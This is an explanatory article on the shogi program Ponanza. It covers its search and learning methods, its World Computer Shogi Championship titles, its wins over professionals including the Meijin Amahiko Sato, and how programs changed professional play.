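# Ponanza: its World Computer Shogi Championship titles and its wins over professional players

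## Shogi and the contests between programs and professionals

Ponanza is a program that plays shogi, or Japanese chess. Issei Yamamoto created it and began entering it in competitions in 2009. It won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2015 and 2016. In 2016 it beat the professional Takayuki Yamasaki by two games to none, and in 2017 it beat Amahiko Sato by the same score while Sato held the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in professional shogi. Those matches ended a decade of public games between programs and professionals. The playing conditions changed a good deal over that decade, and they affect how significant each result is.

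### The game and its difficulty for computers

In shogi, two players start with twenty pieces each on a board of 81 squares, and each tries to checkmate the other's king. Most pieces can promote to a stronger form in the three rows nearest the opponent. The main difference from chess is that players keep the pieces they capture and may later use a turn to put one back on almost any empty square as their own. Players call this a drop.

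Drops make the number of possible games much larger in shogi than in chess. In his 2008 slides *ゲーム木探索の最適制御*, Kunihito Hoki, who wrote the program Bonanza, assumed about 80 legal moves in a typical position. A game lasts around 115 moves, counting each side's moves separately, which gives 80^115, or roughly 10^219, possible games. This is close to the usual estimate of 10^220, which Hoki's slides list alongside 10^120 for chess and 10^360 for Go. The chess figure comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1950 assumed about a thousand continuations for each pair of moves and forty such pairs in a game. In *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋*, Hitoshi Matsubara, a computer scientist who later led the computer side in a match against a professional, gives the same figures for shogi and chess and attributes the difference to the reuse of captured pieces.

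Nobody can search chess or shogi to the end, so the totals are only a rough guide to difficulty. A program looks some moves ahead, stops, and scores the position it has reached. A practical difficulty in shogi is finding a safe place to stop, because a single drop can turn a quiet position into a mating attack. Shogi programs also cannot consult databases of perfect play, as chess programs can once few pieces remain, because all forty shogi pieces stay in play. Early shogi programs were, however, very good at finding forced checkmates.

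Matsubara believed that simply carrying over the methods that had worked in chess would not be enough to beat the Meijin. Shogi programs reached the level of a graded amateur only in the mid-1990s, around the time IBM's Deep Blue was beating the world chess champion. After that, they improved by about one amateur grade every two years.

### Professionals and titles

A shogi professional holds a licence from the Japan Shogi Association and a rank from 4-dan to 9-dan. Players usually qualify through the Association's apprentice school, the Shoreikai. According to the professional Kazuki Kimura, this usually takes about ten years, and it took him twelve (Kimura, in *人工知能について思うこと*). Women's professionals have a separate system of grades and titles, which matters for one of the matches below.

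Titles are a better guide than rank to who is strongest at a given moment. Until 2017 there were seven major titles, and the Meijin and the Ryuo ranked above the others. Games in the Meijin match last two days, with nine hours for each player, and the first to win four games wins the match (Gakusei Shinbun, *The 82nd Meijin title match, Game 1*, 2024). A conversation between the champions Yoshiharu Habu and Fujii in *対局というコミュニケーション* introduces the Ryuo as the highest of the title matches. Habu had held all seven titles at once at the age of 25.

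The Eio is a newer title. The Association and the internet company Dwango set it up in 2015 as a tournament to choose a human representative for the matches against programs. It became the eighth major title only in May 2017, when those matches were ending. Sato was both Eio and Meijin when Ponanza won in 2017, but the Meijin title marked him as one of the very best players.

### Three contests with similar names

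The World Computer Shogi Championship is for programs only. The Computer Shogi Association, a body of programmers and researchers, has run it since December 1990, nearly always once a year. Between 37 and 51 programs took part in each edition from 2011 to 2016, according to histories by Takenobu Takizawa of Waseda University, including *世界コンピュータ将棋選手権の歴史* (2021). Qualifying rounds reduce the field to eight programs, which then all play one another. Entrants bring their own hardware, which has included ordinary PCs, clusters of machines and purpose-built chips.

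The Denou Tournament is also for programs only, but Dwango and the Japan Shogi Association created it to pick opponents for professionals. It began in November 2013. The organisers supply the machines, so no program gains an advantage from a more powerful computer. For the third edition, in late 2015, each machine was a desktop PC with an Intel Core i7-6700K processor and 32 gigabytes of memory, and the rules banned overclocking (Dwango and the Japan Shogi Association's *第3回 将棋電王トーナメント ルール* (2015)). The winner received three million yen and had to play the professionals' representative.

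The Denou-sen, a series of matches between professional shogi players and programs, ran from 2012 to 2017. The organisers numbered the first three editions, from 2012 to 2014, called the 2015 match the "Final", and restarted the numbering in 2016 with a new format. The "second" Denou-sen can therefore mean either the 2013 team match or the 2017 match in which the Meijin lost.

### Single games, 2007 to 2012

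Around 2005, when programs were starting to beat strong amateurs, the Japan Shogi Association barred professionals from playing computers without permission. Over the next five years it allowed only two important public games.

In the first, on 21 March 2007, Akira Watanabe, who then held the Ryuo title, played Bonanza, which had won the world championship the year before with a scoring system tuned on the game records of strong players. They played without a handicap, with two hours each and then a minute a move, and Watanabe won in 112 moves. Takizawa (2019) records in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(5)* that the game was close for long enough to startle the spectators and earned Bonanza recognition as the equal of a 2-dan apprentice, which was still well short of a professional.

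The second game followed a formal challenge from Japan's main computing society. On 11 October 2010 the society's system, Akara 2010, played Ichiyo Shimizu, a leading women's professional, at the University of Tokyo. Akara ran on more than a hundred computers and combined four championship-winning programs that voted on each move. Gekisashi had three votes and the others two each, so Gekisashi's choice prevailed if the four split evenly. The programs calculated for about two minutes and then compared their choices. If their choices differed, they continued calculating, for up to eight minutes in total.

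Shimizu kept the game even into the middle game, then ran short of time, erred when she had only one minute per move, and lost in 86 moves. Matsubara, who was in charge of the computer side, calls the game the first win by a shogi program over a professional. Takizawa's later list of the main professional games omits it, presumably because women's professionals belong to a separate category.

Shimizu had borrowed all four programs to practise against before the match. Matsubara's team had in mind the Deep Blue match, which some observers thought unfair because IBM had studied Garry Kasparov's games while telling him nothing about the machine. The loan was only a partial remedy, since the programs would be stronger on the match hardware, but it let Shimizu learn how they tended to play.

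Kunio Yonenaga, a former Meijin who had retired from play and was by then president of the Association, watched the 2011 world championship and offered to play the winner on even terms. That was Bonkras, a modified version of Bonanza. Its developer gave Yonenaga a PC with the program installed, and Bonanza's developer told him that an odd king move at the very start tended to make programs of the Bonanza family behave strangely. Yonenaga played many practice games and used the move in the match, the first Denou-sen, which was held on 14 January 2012 with three hours for each player. Takizawa's *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)* recounts that his plan to smother the program's attack seemed to be working for a while, but Bonkras broke through and won. Straight after the game, Yonenaga announced that five active professionals would play the five best programs from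 the next championship.

### The team matches, 2013 to 2015

All fifteen team games were played without a handicap, and a player whose main time ran out had one minute per move. The dates and time limits below come from Takizawa.

| Date | Professional | Program | Hours each | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2013 | Koru Abe, 4-dan | Shueso | 4 | Professional |
| 30 March 2013 | Shinichi Sato, 4-dan | Ponanza | 4 | Program |
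| 6 April 2013 | Kohei Funae, 5-dan | Tsutsukana | 4 | Program |
| 13 April 2013 | Yasuaki Tsukada, 9-dan | Puella α | 4 | Draw |
| 20 April 2013 | Hiroyuki Miura, 8-dan | GPS Shogi | 4 | Program |
| 15 March 2014 | Tatsuya Sugai, 5-dan | Shueso | 5 | Program |
| 22 March 2014 | Shinya Sato, 6-dan | Yaneura-O | 5 | Program |
| 29 March 2014 | Masayuki Toyoshima, 7-dan | YSS | 5 | Professional |
| 5 April 2014 | Taku Morishita, 9-dan | Tsutsukana | 5 | Program |
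| 12 April 2014 | Nobuyuki Yashiki, 9-dan | Ponanza | 5 | Program |
| 14 March 2015 | Shintaro Saito, 5-dan | Apery | 5 | Professional |
| 21 March 2015 | Takuya Nagase, 6-dan | Selene | 5 | Professional |
| 28 March 2015 | Akira Inaba, 7-dan | Yaneura-O | 5 | Program |
| 4 April 2015 | Yasuaki Murayama, 7-dan | Ponanza | 5 | Program |
| 11 April 2015 | Chikara Akutsu, 8-dan | AWAKE | 5 | Professional |

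Against the professionals, the programs had three wins, one loss and a draw in 2013, four wins and one loss in 2014, and two wins and three losses in 2015. Including the win over Yonenaga, they had ten wins, five losses and a draw.

In 2013 the programmers used whatever hardware they could assemble. Tsutsukana ran on one processor, while GPS Shogi ran on 667 and examined about 280 million positions a second. For 2014, the organisers selected the programs through the Denou Tournament and limited each to a single six-core processor, on which the strongest examined three or four million positions a second. The programmers could not change their programs after the tournament, and the professionals practised against the versions they would meet.

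All of this should have favoured the humans, but they did worse than the year before. The most natural explanation is that the programs had improved by more than the loss of hardware weakened them, although five games against a different set of professionals aren't enough to confirm it. Two rematches gave conflicting evidence. Funae beat the unchanged 2013 version of Tsutsukana on a six-core machine that December. Sugai lost to Shueso again in July 2014, in a game with eight hours for each player.

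Some professionals attributed the programs' advantage partly to their lack of human reluctance and fear. The anthropologist Akinori Kubo collected several such views in *揺れ動くアナロジー* (Kubo 2016). Abe, the only professional to win in 2013, observed that people avoid calculating lines that look bad for them, while a program works through those lines and plays them if they hold up. Tetsuro Itodani, a holder of the Ryuo title, made a similar point about the "bear in the hole", a fortress with the king in the corner behind a wall of pieces. It takes many moves to build, but this is worthwhile between humans because a player with a safe king is less afraid and makes fewer mistakes. Against a program, the player uses up the same moves without gaining that benefit. Shinya Sato built the fortress in 2014 and lost to Yaneura-O, which used a formation that professionals considered inferior and rarely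 played any more.

By 2015 some professionals were using their preparation to look for faults in the programs. The clearest case is Nagase's game against Selene, in which Nagase moved a bishop into the promotion zone and declined to promote it. A promoted bishop keeps all its old moves and gains new ones, so a human almost never has a reason to do this. Some programmers therefore left such moves out of the search to save time; Takizawa notes that Bonanza did so. According to Yano's (2017) student thesis on the psychology of these matches, *戦略的状況において事前情報はプレーヤーの行動に影響を及ぼすか*, Selene failed to handle the move, and the resulting error decided the game. Yano does not trace the cause, though a shortcut like Bonanza's would explain it. Nagase said afterwards that the aim had been to play an opening outside the usual theory and to get past the middle game, where the program was strongest.

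Yano counts Akutsu among the players who tried to exploit program errors with moves they would not make in a normal game, and takes this as a sign that the professionals were intimidated. That seems harsh, since the organisers had lent out the programs for study and finding an opponent's weakness is ordinary preparation. Given these tactics, though, the 3–2 score is good evidence that a professional with time to study a fixed program could find weaknesses in it, but much weaker evidence that humans had caught up in ordinary play.

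### The two-game match

After the 2015 match, Dwango and the Association replaced the team format with two games between the winners of the Eio tournament and the Denou Tournament, with each side moving first in one game. The 2016 games were to last two days, with eight hours for each side, close to the conditions of a Meijin match. The professional would seal a move in an envelope on the first evening, and the program had to stop calculating until the next morning (Denou-sen match rules (2016)). In 2017 the games went back to one day, with five hours for each side. Kimura explains that the organisers considered what would suit the human player, for whom three hours seemed rather short and six seemed likely to be tiring.

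The practice rules became much more precise. The winning programmer had to submit a final version by 23 December 2015, more than three months before the first game, and could not change it afterwards. The organisers gave the program's settings to the professional, who could study it from the end of December. Dwango and the Association also prohibited any code meant to spoil that study, such as code that made the program play differently under certain conditions. They let the programmer adjust how randomly the program chose its moves against professionals. That permission matters after 2015 because a professional who finds a winning line at home can repeat it only if the program gives the same replies.

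Professionals could choose whether to enter the Eio tournament. In the first, 154 entered and five declined, including Habu and Watanabe, who both held major titles. The winner was therefore not necessarily the strongest professional. Yamasaki, then 8-dan, won it in December 2015. Four professionals, including Watanabe, declined to enter the second tournament, but Habu entered. Sato won it in December 2016 while he was Meijin, so the match against a program would feature a reigning holder of one of the top two titles. In February 2017, before the match began, the organisers announced that it would be the last.

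## How Ponanza worked and which championships it won

Ponanza was the program in both two-game matches. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, explains that Yamamoto chose the name out of respect for Bonanza and called the program a lesser copy of it. Ponanza mainly took from Bonanza a method of learning from expert games. The championship's entry lists have a column for borrowed code. In the 2015 list, which Grimbergen (2015) posted as *The 25th World Computer Shogi Championships*, several rivals' entries in that column name Bonanza, while Ponanza's is blank.

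### The developers

The entry lists are also the best evidence of who built the program. The 2009 list, *WCSC19 Participant List*, names Yamamoto and Hiroshi Onuki as newcomers with Ponanza. Yamamoto is the only developer named in *WCSC20 Participant List* for 2010, *The 22nd World Computer Shogi Championship Applicant List* for 2012 and *The 23rd World Computer Shogi Championship Applicant List* for 2013. By 2015 the developers were Yamamoto and Akira Shimoyama. Shimoyama had also started in 2009, with a separate program, Blunder, that reached the final in 2011 and 2012.

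The Government of Japan credits Ponanza to unnamed engineers at HEROZ, an AI company founded in 2009. The championship lists include individuals' names but not the company's.

### Searching the tree of moves

Like the other leading shogi programs of its time, Ponanza scored the positions at the end of its search with a formula called an evaluation function, then worked back to the move that led to the best score against good replies. Shiba and Noda, in *将棋AIの進化と最前線* (2025), give an example in which the program has two possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The replies to the first move lead to positions worth 7, 3 and 5 to the program, and the replies to the second lead to positions worth 2, 4 and 1. The opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score, so the first move is worth 3 and the second is worth 1, and the program plays the first.

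This procedure is called minimax search. A refinement called alpha–beta search gives the same answer with less work. Once the program has calculated that its first move is worth 3 and finds a reply that limits the second move to 2, it can reject the second move without examining the other two replies, since they cannot raise the move's value above 2.

In its 2013 game against a professional, Ponanza ran on ten machines and examined about 30 million positions a second. According to the entry list, it used nine four-core PCs in the championship that May. In 2014, the Denou-sen limited programs to one six-core processor, which cut Ponanza's speed to about 3 million positions a second.

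A tenfold loss of speed reduces search depth only a little, because the tree grows so quickly. With about 80 legal moves in a position, alpha–beta search at its most efficient multiplies the work by about nine, the square root of 80, for every further move it looks ahead. A program that runs ten times faster can therefore look roughly one move further ahead. Real programs also skip lines that look unpromising, so they gain somewhat more than that, but the quality of the scores at the end of each line also matters a great deal.

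### Learning from professional games

Those scores were the hard part in shogi. IBM's engineers and their chess advisers set the 8,150 weights in Deep Blue's evaluation function by hand. Counting the pieces is a good guide to who is ahead in chess, but it matters less in shogi, especially late in the game, when a well-placed attacker near the king can be worth more than many captured pieces.

In Bonanza, Hoki gave a weight to every arrangement of three pieces that included at least one king. The program scored a position by adding up the weights for all the arrangements on the board, along with more conventional terms such as the value of each piece. Igami puts the total at 50 million weights, far too many to set by hand, so Hoki had the computer set them from about 50,000 official games between professionals.

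The method, comparison training, adjusts the evaluation function so that it scores the move an expert played higher than the other legal moves. Gerald Tesauro had devised it for backgammon and later used it to tune fewer than two hundred weights in a chess program. At least two other shogi programmers were experimenting with machine learning before Bonanza appeared, but according to Igami, shogi programmers generally agree that Hoki was the first to build an evaluation function this way.

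Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, set out the version that Bonanza used when it won the 2013 championship. The main part of the quantity to be minimised is

J(w) = Σₚ Σₘ T( s(p.dₚ, w) − s(p.m, w) ),  where T(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(ax))

Here w is the full list of weights, p runs over the positions in the expert games, dₚ is the expert's move in position p, and m runs over all the other legal moves. The score that a shallow search gives after move m is s(p.m, w), and a is a positive constant. T is close to 0 when the expert's move scores far above the alternative and close to 1 when it scores far below. J is therefore a smoothed count of the moves that the program wrongly ranks above the expert's. The smoothing lets the computer work out which small change in each weight would reduce J.

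Suppose an expert moved a gold, one of the king's usual defenders, next to the king instead of capturing a pawn. This simplified example ignores the search and uses only two weights, 70 points for a gold beside the king and 100 for an extra pawn. The program scores the expert's move at 70 and the capture at 100, so it would choose the capture. Subtracting the capture's score from the expert move's gives −30, and with a = 0.05, T is 0.82.

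Raising the gold's weight or lowering the pawn's would reduce T. If each round of training moves both weights by one point, both moves score 85 after fifteen rounds, and T is 0.5. After twenty rounds, the expert's move leads by 90 to 80 and T has fallen to 0.38. In real training, the same weights appear in many other positions. The pawn's value matters in nearly all of them, so training on them would raise it again, and most of the correction would remain in the gold's weight.

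The search makes this harder than in the example, because a move's score comes from a position several moves later, and changing the weights can change which position that is. Hoki and Kaneko therefore search all the training positions with the current weights, adjust the weights slightly, and search again. Extra terms in the formula keep the weights within a sensible range. These restrictions matter because 50,000 games of about 100 moves provide only about 5 million examples, a tenth of the number of weights. Hoki also tried adding 50,000 unofficial games from the internet, but they made Bonanza weaker.

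The best evidence that comparison training itself helps comes from Chinese chess. In *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2018) replaced one program's hand-set weights with trained ones and left its features and search unchanged. The trained version won 83 per cent of games against the original, or 87 per cent when both versions used separate weights for the opening and the endgame.

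A program that learns from professionals in this way can still become stronger than they are. Training adjusts the evaluation function so that a shallow search picks the expert's move, and in a real game the program uses the same function with a much deeper search. But the method also treats every professional move as correct, including the mistakes.

### Learning from its own games

From 2014, Yamamoto had Ponanza play against itself to look for better weights than those it had learned from professional games. The published evidence gave little reason to expect success. In a 2014 review of the field, Hoki and Kaneko knew of no decent evaluation function for chess-like games that a program had learned from wins and losses. Chess programs that improved through their own play were also still weaker than the best hand-tuned ones.

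Shiba and Noda describe the training method that shogi programs later settled on. The program plays a great many games against itself and stores each position with its search score and the game's eventual result. Training then adjusts the evaluation function to fit these results and the search's deeper calculation, instead of the moves humans chose. As the program improves, it can produce better games to learn from.

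Ponanza finished second in the 2014 championship and then won the next two without losing a game in either final. Self-play may explain the improvement, but Shimoyama had joined by 2015 and the hardware varied from year to year, so the results alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

The 2017 entry, Ponanza Chainer, added deep learning and was named after Chainer, a software framework for building neural networks with many layers. An evaluation function like Bonanza's adds up weights for arrangements that a programmer has specified in advance, while a deep network can form its own combinations of features. But deep networks are slower. Even among current programs, Shiba and Noda contrast fast ones that judge each position less accurately with slower deep-learning ones that judge it more accurately.

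Takizawa credits Ponanza with successfully bringing deep learning into computer shogi. Ponanza Chainer's second-place finish shows that Ponanza combined with deep learning could compete at the highest level, but it doesn't show how much the neural network contributed.

### The championship record

Ponanza won the World Computer Shogi Championship twice, in 2015 and 2016. Its first two results come from the entry lists, which number returning programs by their finish the year before. The rest come from Takizawa's histories and Takizawa (2024), in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)*.

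| Year | Entrants | Ponanza's result | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 42 | 31st | GPS Shogi |
| 2010 | 42 | 11th | Gekisashi |
| 2011 | 37 | 5th (3 wins, 3 losses, 1 draw in the final) | Bonkras |
| 2012 | 42 | 4th (4–3) | GPS Shogi |
| 2013 | 40 | 2nd on tie-break (5–2) | Bonanza |
| 2014 | 38 | 2nd on tie-break (5–2) | Apery |
| 2015 | 39 | 1st (7–0) | Ponanza |
| 2016 | 51 | 1st (7–0) | Ponanza |
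| 2017 | 50 | 2nd, as Ponanza Chainer | elmo |

In one of its early losses, in 2010, the still crude Ponanza ran out of time after 337 moves against Inaniwa Shogi, a program that kept its pawns at home behind several defenders and waited for opponents to use up their time. According to Takizawa, a slightly longer search would find a way to break through, but a short one would not.

Ponanza missed the 2013 title by one tie-break point. Bonanza, Ponanza and GPS Shogi all finished the final with five wins and two losses, and the tie-break added up the wins of the opponents each had beaten. Bonanza took the title with 16 points to Ponanza's 15 and GPS Shogi's 14, even though Ponanza had beaten it. In 2014 Ponanza won its first five games in the final but lost the last two, to Apery and YSS. Apery, which had only just qualified for the final in eighth place, took the title by 15 points to 14.

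The 2015 championship was far less close. Ponanza lost one qualifying game, to AWAKE, and then won all seven games in the final, including a rematch with AWAKE. Takizawa notes that no program had done this in ten years. Ponanza won all seven final games again in 2016, finishing ahead of Gikou. If it had had an even chance in each of the fourteen games, the probability of winning them all would have been about one in 16,000, so luck does not plausibly explain the two titles.

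Ponanza won the Denou Tournament, where all programs ran on standard computers, in 2013, 2015 and 2016, and finished second to AWAKE in 2014. In 2015 and 2016 it also won the World Computer Shogi Championship, where entrants chose their own hardware. Winning under both conditions suggests that its software was better. The championship wins alone could be due to better hardware, since the 2015 list says only that Ponanza would use "various machines".

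### How other programs overtook it

The first-time champion elmo beat Ponanza Chainer to the 2017 title. Makoto Takizawa (not the historian Takenobu Takizawa) had written elmo as an evaluation function and a collection of opening moves, and ran it with the search from another program, Yaneura-O. Combining parts this way had become common. The championship had allowed entrants to reuse approved code since 2005, and the number using Bonanza's code rose from five in 2011 to ten in 2013. Takizawa has no doubt that this sharing made the programs improve faster.

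Heisei Shogi Gassen Ponpoko, from a team that included Noda, won the Denou Tournament that November. Ponanza finished third, and elmo missed the top five. Ponanza doesn't appear among the top three in any later world championship up to 2024.

A much larger jump followed within weeks, when DeepMind published *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* in December 2017. The paper introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and learned entirely by playing against itself. In a 100-game match against elmo, it won 90, lost 8 and drew 2. It examined only about 40,000 positions a second, compared with elmo's 35 million, so its advantage came from judging positions better and choosing more carefully which lines to follow.

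AlphaZero had passed elmo's level after less than two hours of training, but Tseng and colleagues report that this took 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, which is too expensive for many developers. AlphaZero never played Ponanza. But elmo had finished ahead of Ponanza Chainer only seven months earlier, and AlphaZero beat elmo by 90 to 8, so it was very probably much stronger than Ponanza too.

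Shogi programmers found ways to use neural networks with less computation. In 2018 Yu Nasu introduced NNUE, a small network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Its input records where each king stands in relation to every other piece, and since one move changes only a few of those relations, the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. Other programs followed AlphaZero more closely, with larger networks running on graphics processors. One of them, dlshogi with HEROZ, won the championship in 2022 and 2023. An NNUE program named "Hey, you wanna be a CSA member?" won in 2024. Shiba and Noda describe how developers now combine the two approaches by having a large network score positions and training a small, fast one to reproduce the scores.

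In *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May, 2016)*, Takizawa (2016) rated the best programs about as strong as the top professionals. By 2024 Takizawa considered them far stronger, and professionals who watched that year's championship agreed.

In games between programs, the side that moves first has also come to win more often. It won 51 per cent of the decisive games in the finals of the five championships up to 2016, and 58 per cent in the five up to 2024. Draws rose from under 1 per cent of games to 10 per cent over the same period. The 2026 championship attracted 55 programs, and a first-time entrant, Hisui, won it. Hiru News, in *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*, reports that the first mover's winning rate in that final was 83.9 per cent. A final has only 28 games, so the exact figure could easily be due to chance, but the increase was large enough that people at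 the tournament worried programs might eventually find a way for the first player to win every time.

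## Ponanza's games against professionals, from 2013 to the defeat of the Meijin

Ponanza played seven public games against professionals in the Denou-sen and won all of them. The first three were in the team matches, each against a different player. The other four made up the matches with Yamasaki in 2016 and Amahiko Sato in 2017. All seven were even games, with one minute per move once the main time ran out. The details below come from Takizawa.

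| Date | Professional | Moved first | Hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2013 | Shinichi Sato, 4-dan | Ponanza | 4 |
| 12 April 2014 | Nobuyuki Yashiki, 9-dan | Yashiki | 5 |
| 4 April 2015 | Yasuaki Murayama, 7-dan | Ponanza | 5 |
| 9–10 April 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki, 8-dan | Ponanza | 8 |
| 21–22 May 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki, 8-dan | Yamasaki | 8 |
| 1 April 2017 | Amahiko Sato, Meijin | Ponanza | 5 |
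| 20 May 2017 | Amahiko Sato, Meijin | Sato | 5 |

Ponanza moved first in four games and second in three. Moving first is only a small advantage between humans. Noboru Kosaku, a strong amateur, analysed eleven years of official professional games in *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響* and found that the side moving first won 52 per cent of those played in the 2016 season.

### The three team games

Shinichi Sato (not the Sato who later became Meijin) was the first active professional to lose to a program in public. The Japan Times (2013) reported that he had the better position against Ponanza until the middle of the game, then began making mistakes. The game lasted 141 moves. At the end, Sato had one minute left of his four hours, and Ponanza had about half an hour.

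Kimura describes two worries that might explain such a reversal. Professionals knew how good programs were in the endgame, so they felt they had to build a lead before it began. They also dreaded the shame of losing. Kimura thinks these worries made players hesitate when they should have committed to an attack. Kimura had lost a handicap game to a program in 2005, and did not want to play in the Denou-sen because preparing would have taken too much time from ordinary tournaments.

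Yashiki was a much stronger opponent, a member of class A, the top division of the league that determines who challenges the Meijin. Yashiki moved first and lost in 130 moves, using all five hours while Ponanza had nine minutes left. Ponanza dropped a lance on move 60 and a silver on move 88, and Watanabe wrote in a blog post that a human could not have thought of such moves. Watanabe wasn't sure they were the best available, but found the game incredible to watch.

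Ponanza beat Murayama in 2015. That year, Nagase and Akutsu played for program errors against Selene and AWAKE, respectively, and won. Murayama also had a program to study beforehand, but he may not have found a weakness in time. His loss therefore doesn't show that Ponanza was harder to exploit than AWAKE, which had finished ahead of it in the qualifying tournament.

### Yamasaki in 2016

Yamasaki played the Denou-sen version of Ponanza, the program that had won the 2015 world championship. Under the match rules, it ran on the same desktop PC as in the Denou Tournament. Yamasaki had been able to study a copy since the end of 2015.

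The games took place at two temples, Chuson-ji and Enryaku-ji. A robot arm moved Ponanza's pieces. Ponanza's clock stopped when its move appeared on the screen, and Yamasaki's started only after the arm had made the move and an official had read it aloud, so neither side lost time because the arm was slow. During play, the operator could only enter moves and pause the program overnight, unless a fault occurred. If the software caused the fault, the repair time was deducted from Ponanza's clock. Yamamoto could resign for the program, and had to keep a log of its calculations in case anyone alleged cheating.

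Ponanza could also keep calculating during the meal breaks, which totaled two and a half hours over the two days. Yamasaki could think during the breaks too, but he also needed the time to eat and rest.

In the first game, Ponanza moved first and won in 85 moves. Yamasaki had used 7 hours and 9 minutes and still had 51 minutes left, so he never had to play at a minute a move. He moved first in the second game and lost again.

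### The Meijin in 2017

Amahiko Sato became Meijin in May 2016 by beating Habu. He played his first game against Ponanza at the Toshogu shrine in Nikko and his second at Himeji Castle.

Ponanza opened the first game, on 1 April, with the unusual move that the press reported, moving a gold up beside its rook. Professionals hardly ever do this. According to Kosaku, Ponanza had also opened strangely in the 2015 world championship, moving its king one square forward, which wastes the advantage of moving first. The aim was to get the opponent to move its rook across to the other side of the board, a strategy called ranging rook. Several strong programs scored positions 100 to 200 points worse for a side that had played ranging rook. A pawn is worth roughly 150 points on the scale that Kimura gives.

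An odd first move may also help against a human by making prepared openings less useful. According to JapanesePod101's *Showdown Between AI and Shogi Master*, Sato prepared for the match by borrowing Ponanza and playing more than 150 games against it, but won almost none. After losing the match, he said the program was beyond the level of today's professionals.

The figure of 150 games comes from a lesson on JapanesePod101, a language-learning site, and would be better evidence if it came from Sato himself or the organisers. The lesson wrongly calls this the first contest between a program and a titleholder, although Watanabe was Ryuo when he played Bonanza in 2007. It also describes both of Sato's games as fierce battles. Kosaku, who has reported on the computer championships and plays at a high amateur level, is a better judge of the play and considers the match close to a complete victory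 for Ponanza.

The world championship ran from 3 to 5 May, between Sato's first game and his loss in the second. The program elmo won the title and beat Ponanza Chainer, the newest version of Ponanza, in the last round.

### How much seven wins prove

A 2–0 score is weak evidence by itself. If Ponanza had the same probability p of beating Sato in each game, and the first result had no effect on the second, its probability of winning both games was p². At 95 per cent confidence, we can rule out only values of p for which p² is below 0.05, which means p below about 0.22.

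The score alone doesn't rule out that Sato was a strong favourite in each game and had two bad days. If the two had been equal, Ponanza would still have won both games a quarter of the time. Ponanza would have needed five wins in a row to rule out equality at this level of confidence, since an equal player would win four in a row about 6 per cent of the time and five in a row about 3 per cent of the time.

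Pooling all seven wins gives a much higher lower bound, because p⁷ ≥ 0.05 requires p to be at least about 0.65. But this treats the seven games as repetitions of one contest, even though Ponanza changed from year to year, ran on ten machines in 2013 and one in 2014, and faced opponents ranging from a 4-dan to the Meijin.

If Ponanza's chance of winning differed between games, the calculation only sets a lower limit on the product of the seven probabilities. Suppose it had a 90 per cent chance in each of its first five games. It would then have won all five about 59 per cent of the time, so those wins would be weak evidence of how it would do against a stronger player. Its chance in each game against Sato could be as low as 29 per cent, only slightly above the lower limit of 22 per cent calculated from the Sato games alone. But the program was improving, so its early wins may understate how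 strong it was by 2017.

Ponanza's unbeaten record alone does not show that it was stronger than the other programs in the team matches, which won six games, lost five and drew one. Among several programs of similar strength, one could easily win all three of its games by luck. Ponanza's tournament titles make luck a less likely explanation, but it won them against other programs, which may have different weaknesses from people.

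The practice games are potentially much stronger evidence. Even if "almost none" meant that Sato won ten games out of 150, Ponanza's chance of winning each game would be at least about 89 per cent by the same method. Players often practise at a faster pace than in matches, which favours a program, and they try openings they would not risk in public. But these differences seem unlikely to produce such a one-sided record if the two sides were evenly matched.

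Kimura also thinks, based on the whole record, that Ponanza may have been better than the professionals from quite early on, though Kimura did not want to admit it at the time. In 2014, Kimura heard Hiroyuki Iida, who had left professional play to research AI, say that a program could now beat professionals even after giving up a rook. Kimura wondered what Iida was talking about and guessed that the truth was somewhere between that and an even match.

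### Time limits, fatigue and absent players

Long games tire people but not programs, though they also let people recover from some mistakes that they couldn't in a fast game. Sato had five hours, well short of the nine players have in a Meijin match, but Kimura thinks that was enough for a professional to play at full strength. Kimura also points out that a professional's form varies from day to day, while a program's does not. I think this consistency is part of a program's strength, not an unfair advantage.

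A better objection to the 2016 result is that Habu and Watanabe didn't enter the tournament that Yamasaki won. This objection is weaker for 2017, when Habu did enter and Sato was already Meijin. The Meijin isn't necessarily the strongest player. As *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity* (2022) explains, only members of class A can challenge for the title, so a stronger player in a lower class has to wait. But if Sato really won almost none of the practice games, another professional would have had to be far stronger than he was to make the match close.

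### The end of the series

The organisers had announced in February that the 2017 Denou-sen match would be the last, so Sato's defeat did not cause the series to end. By then the series had achieved much of what Yonenaga wanted from it. Kimura says Yonenaga had long hoped to turn games against programs into large sponsored events, and had restricted unauthorised games partly for that reason.

Ponanza withdrew from the world championship after the match, though it still entered the Denou Tournament in November 2017. The Meijin's defeat removed most of the reason to resume matches between professionals and programs. Kimura said in January 2018 that nobody was likely to want to challenge a program any more. Yamamoto later founded a company to develop self-driving cars.

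### How professionals used the programs

Professionals were already using programs to study, but Kimura noticed a large change in the year after Sato lost. Players often set up a position at the end of a known opening and used a program to analyse the next few moves, which often decide who gets the advantage. They had previously worked on such positions with other professionals, which favoured those who lived near the Association's halls in Tokyo and Osaka. Some now gave up their study groups and worked only with programs.

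Not everyone improved. Kimura compares this to forgetting how to write Chinese characters after years of letting a phone supply them. A player who memorises a program's moves without understanding them may not know how to respond when an opponent plays something else. Kimura advises players to work out an answer first and then use the program to check it.

Openings changed quickly, according to Kosaku's figures. In the May 2017 championship, Ponanza Chainer twice beat the program Yomita with *gangi*, an old formation that leaves the king near the centre with room to escape to either side. Professionals used it in 23 games in the 2016 season and in 120 in the 2017 season, most of them after the championship. Other programs were using similar formations, so Ponanza probably wasn't the only influence. Over the same two seasons, games with the *yagura*, a traditional fortress that takes longer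 to build, fell from 327 to 171. The *yagura* recovered to 408 by 2021, but by then players often attacked before finishing it.

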